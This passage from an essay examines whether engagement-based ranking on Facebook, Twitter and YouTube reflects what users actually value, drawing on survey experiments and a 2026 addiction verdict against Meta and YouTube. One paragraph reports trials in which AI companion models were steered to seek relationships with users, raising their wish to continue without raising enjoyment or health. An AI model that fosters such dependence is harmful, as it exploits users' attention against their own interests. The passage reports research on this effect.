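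Agan and colleagues compared Facebook's News Feed, which learns largely from quick reactions to posts, with its People You May Know feature, which learns from more deliberate decisions about whom to befriend. They asked 662 American users how much they wanted to see each post. Among posts that users wanted equally, the News Feed ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than those by other friends. In India, the difference by religion was 1.11 places. They detected no bias in the friend recommendations in either country.

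This pattern fits their theory, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways. For friend recommendations, the researchers also asked how familiar the recommended person was, which differs from how much the user wanted to see them.

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

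Users rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall than the recent selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement-based tweets also expressed more anger and made users feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter had found in its own experiments that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political content, at least, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

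Ranking by stated preferences has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues reranked each user's tweets this way, the selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility toward the user's opponents hardly changed. For race and religion, however, Agan and colleagues found that stated preferences favored the user's own group less than the News Feed did. Political favoritism may therefore be partly deliberate, in which case asking people what they want will not remove it.

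The Twitter experiment had only about 20 tweets per user to rerank, and people may judge tweets differently when rating each one in a survey than when scrolling past them. They may also give the answers they think they should. Agan and colleagues suggest using a small survey to learn which kinds of content people click on more than they say they want, and then adjusting the rankings. This moves the rankings toward stated preferences, so it works only as well as those preferences reflect what people value.

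### Heavy use that people value

The evidence doesn't justify treating all heavy use as a mistake. Twitter users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall, and Facebook users tended to want the posts that the News Feed ranked higher. Allcott and colleagues attributed only 31 percent of the time people spent on certain apps to self-control problems. Milli and colleagues cite studies showing that users often reached extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites, although many people had feared that YouTube's recommendations were leading them there.

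A person can also value the same activity differently at different times. When the music listener has finished work, an evening with the distracting singer may be what they want. A system would miss this difference if it recorded only total listening time or always classed the singer as a temptation.

Experiments with AI companions give a stronger reason to distinguish how much people use a product from how much they value it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomized trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking models, how much users wanted to continue began to diverge from how much they liked the experience, as Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction predicts for drugs. The trials found no discernible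 benefit to psychological or social health. People may still value conversations that don't improve their health, but a company that treated continued demand as proof of enjoyment would probably overestimate how much these users liked its product.

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young user's social media addiction and awarded $6 million in damages (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube soon followed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). If a company designs a feature to keep people watching whether or not they want to, the time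 they spend with it is poor evidence that they value it. But we can't tell from a verdict about one user how much of everyone else's use is unwanted.
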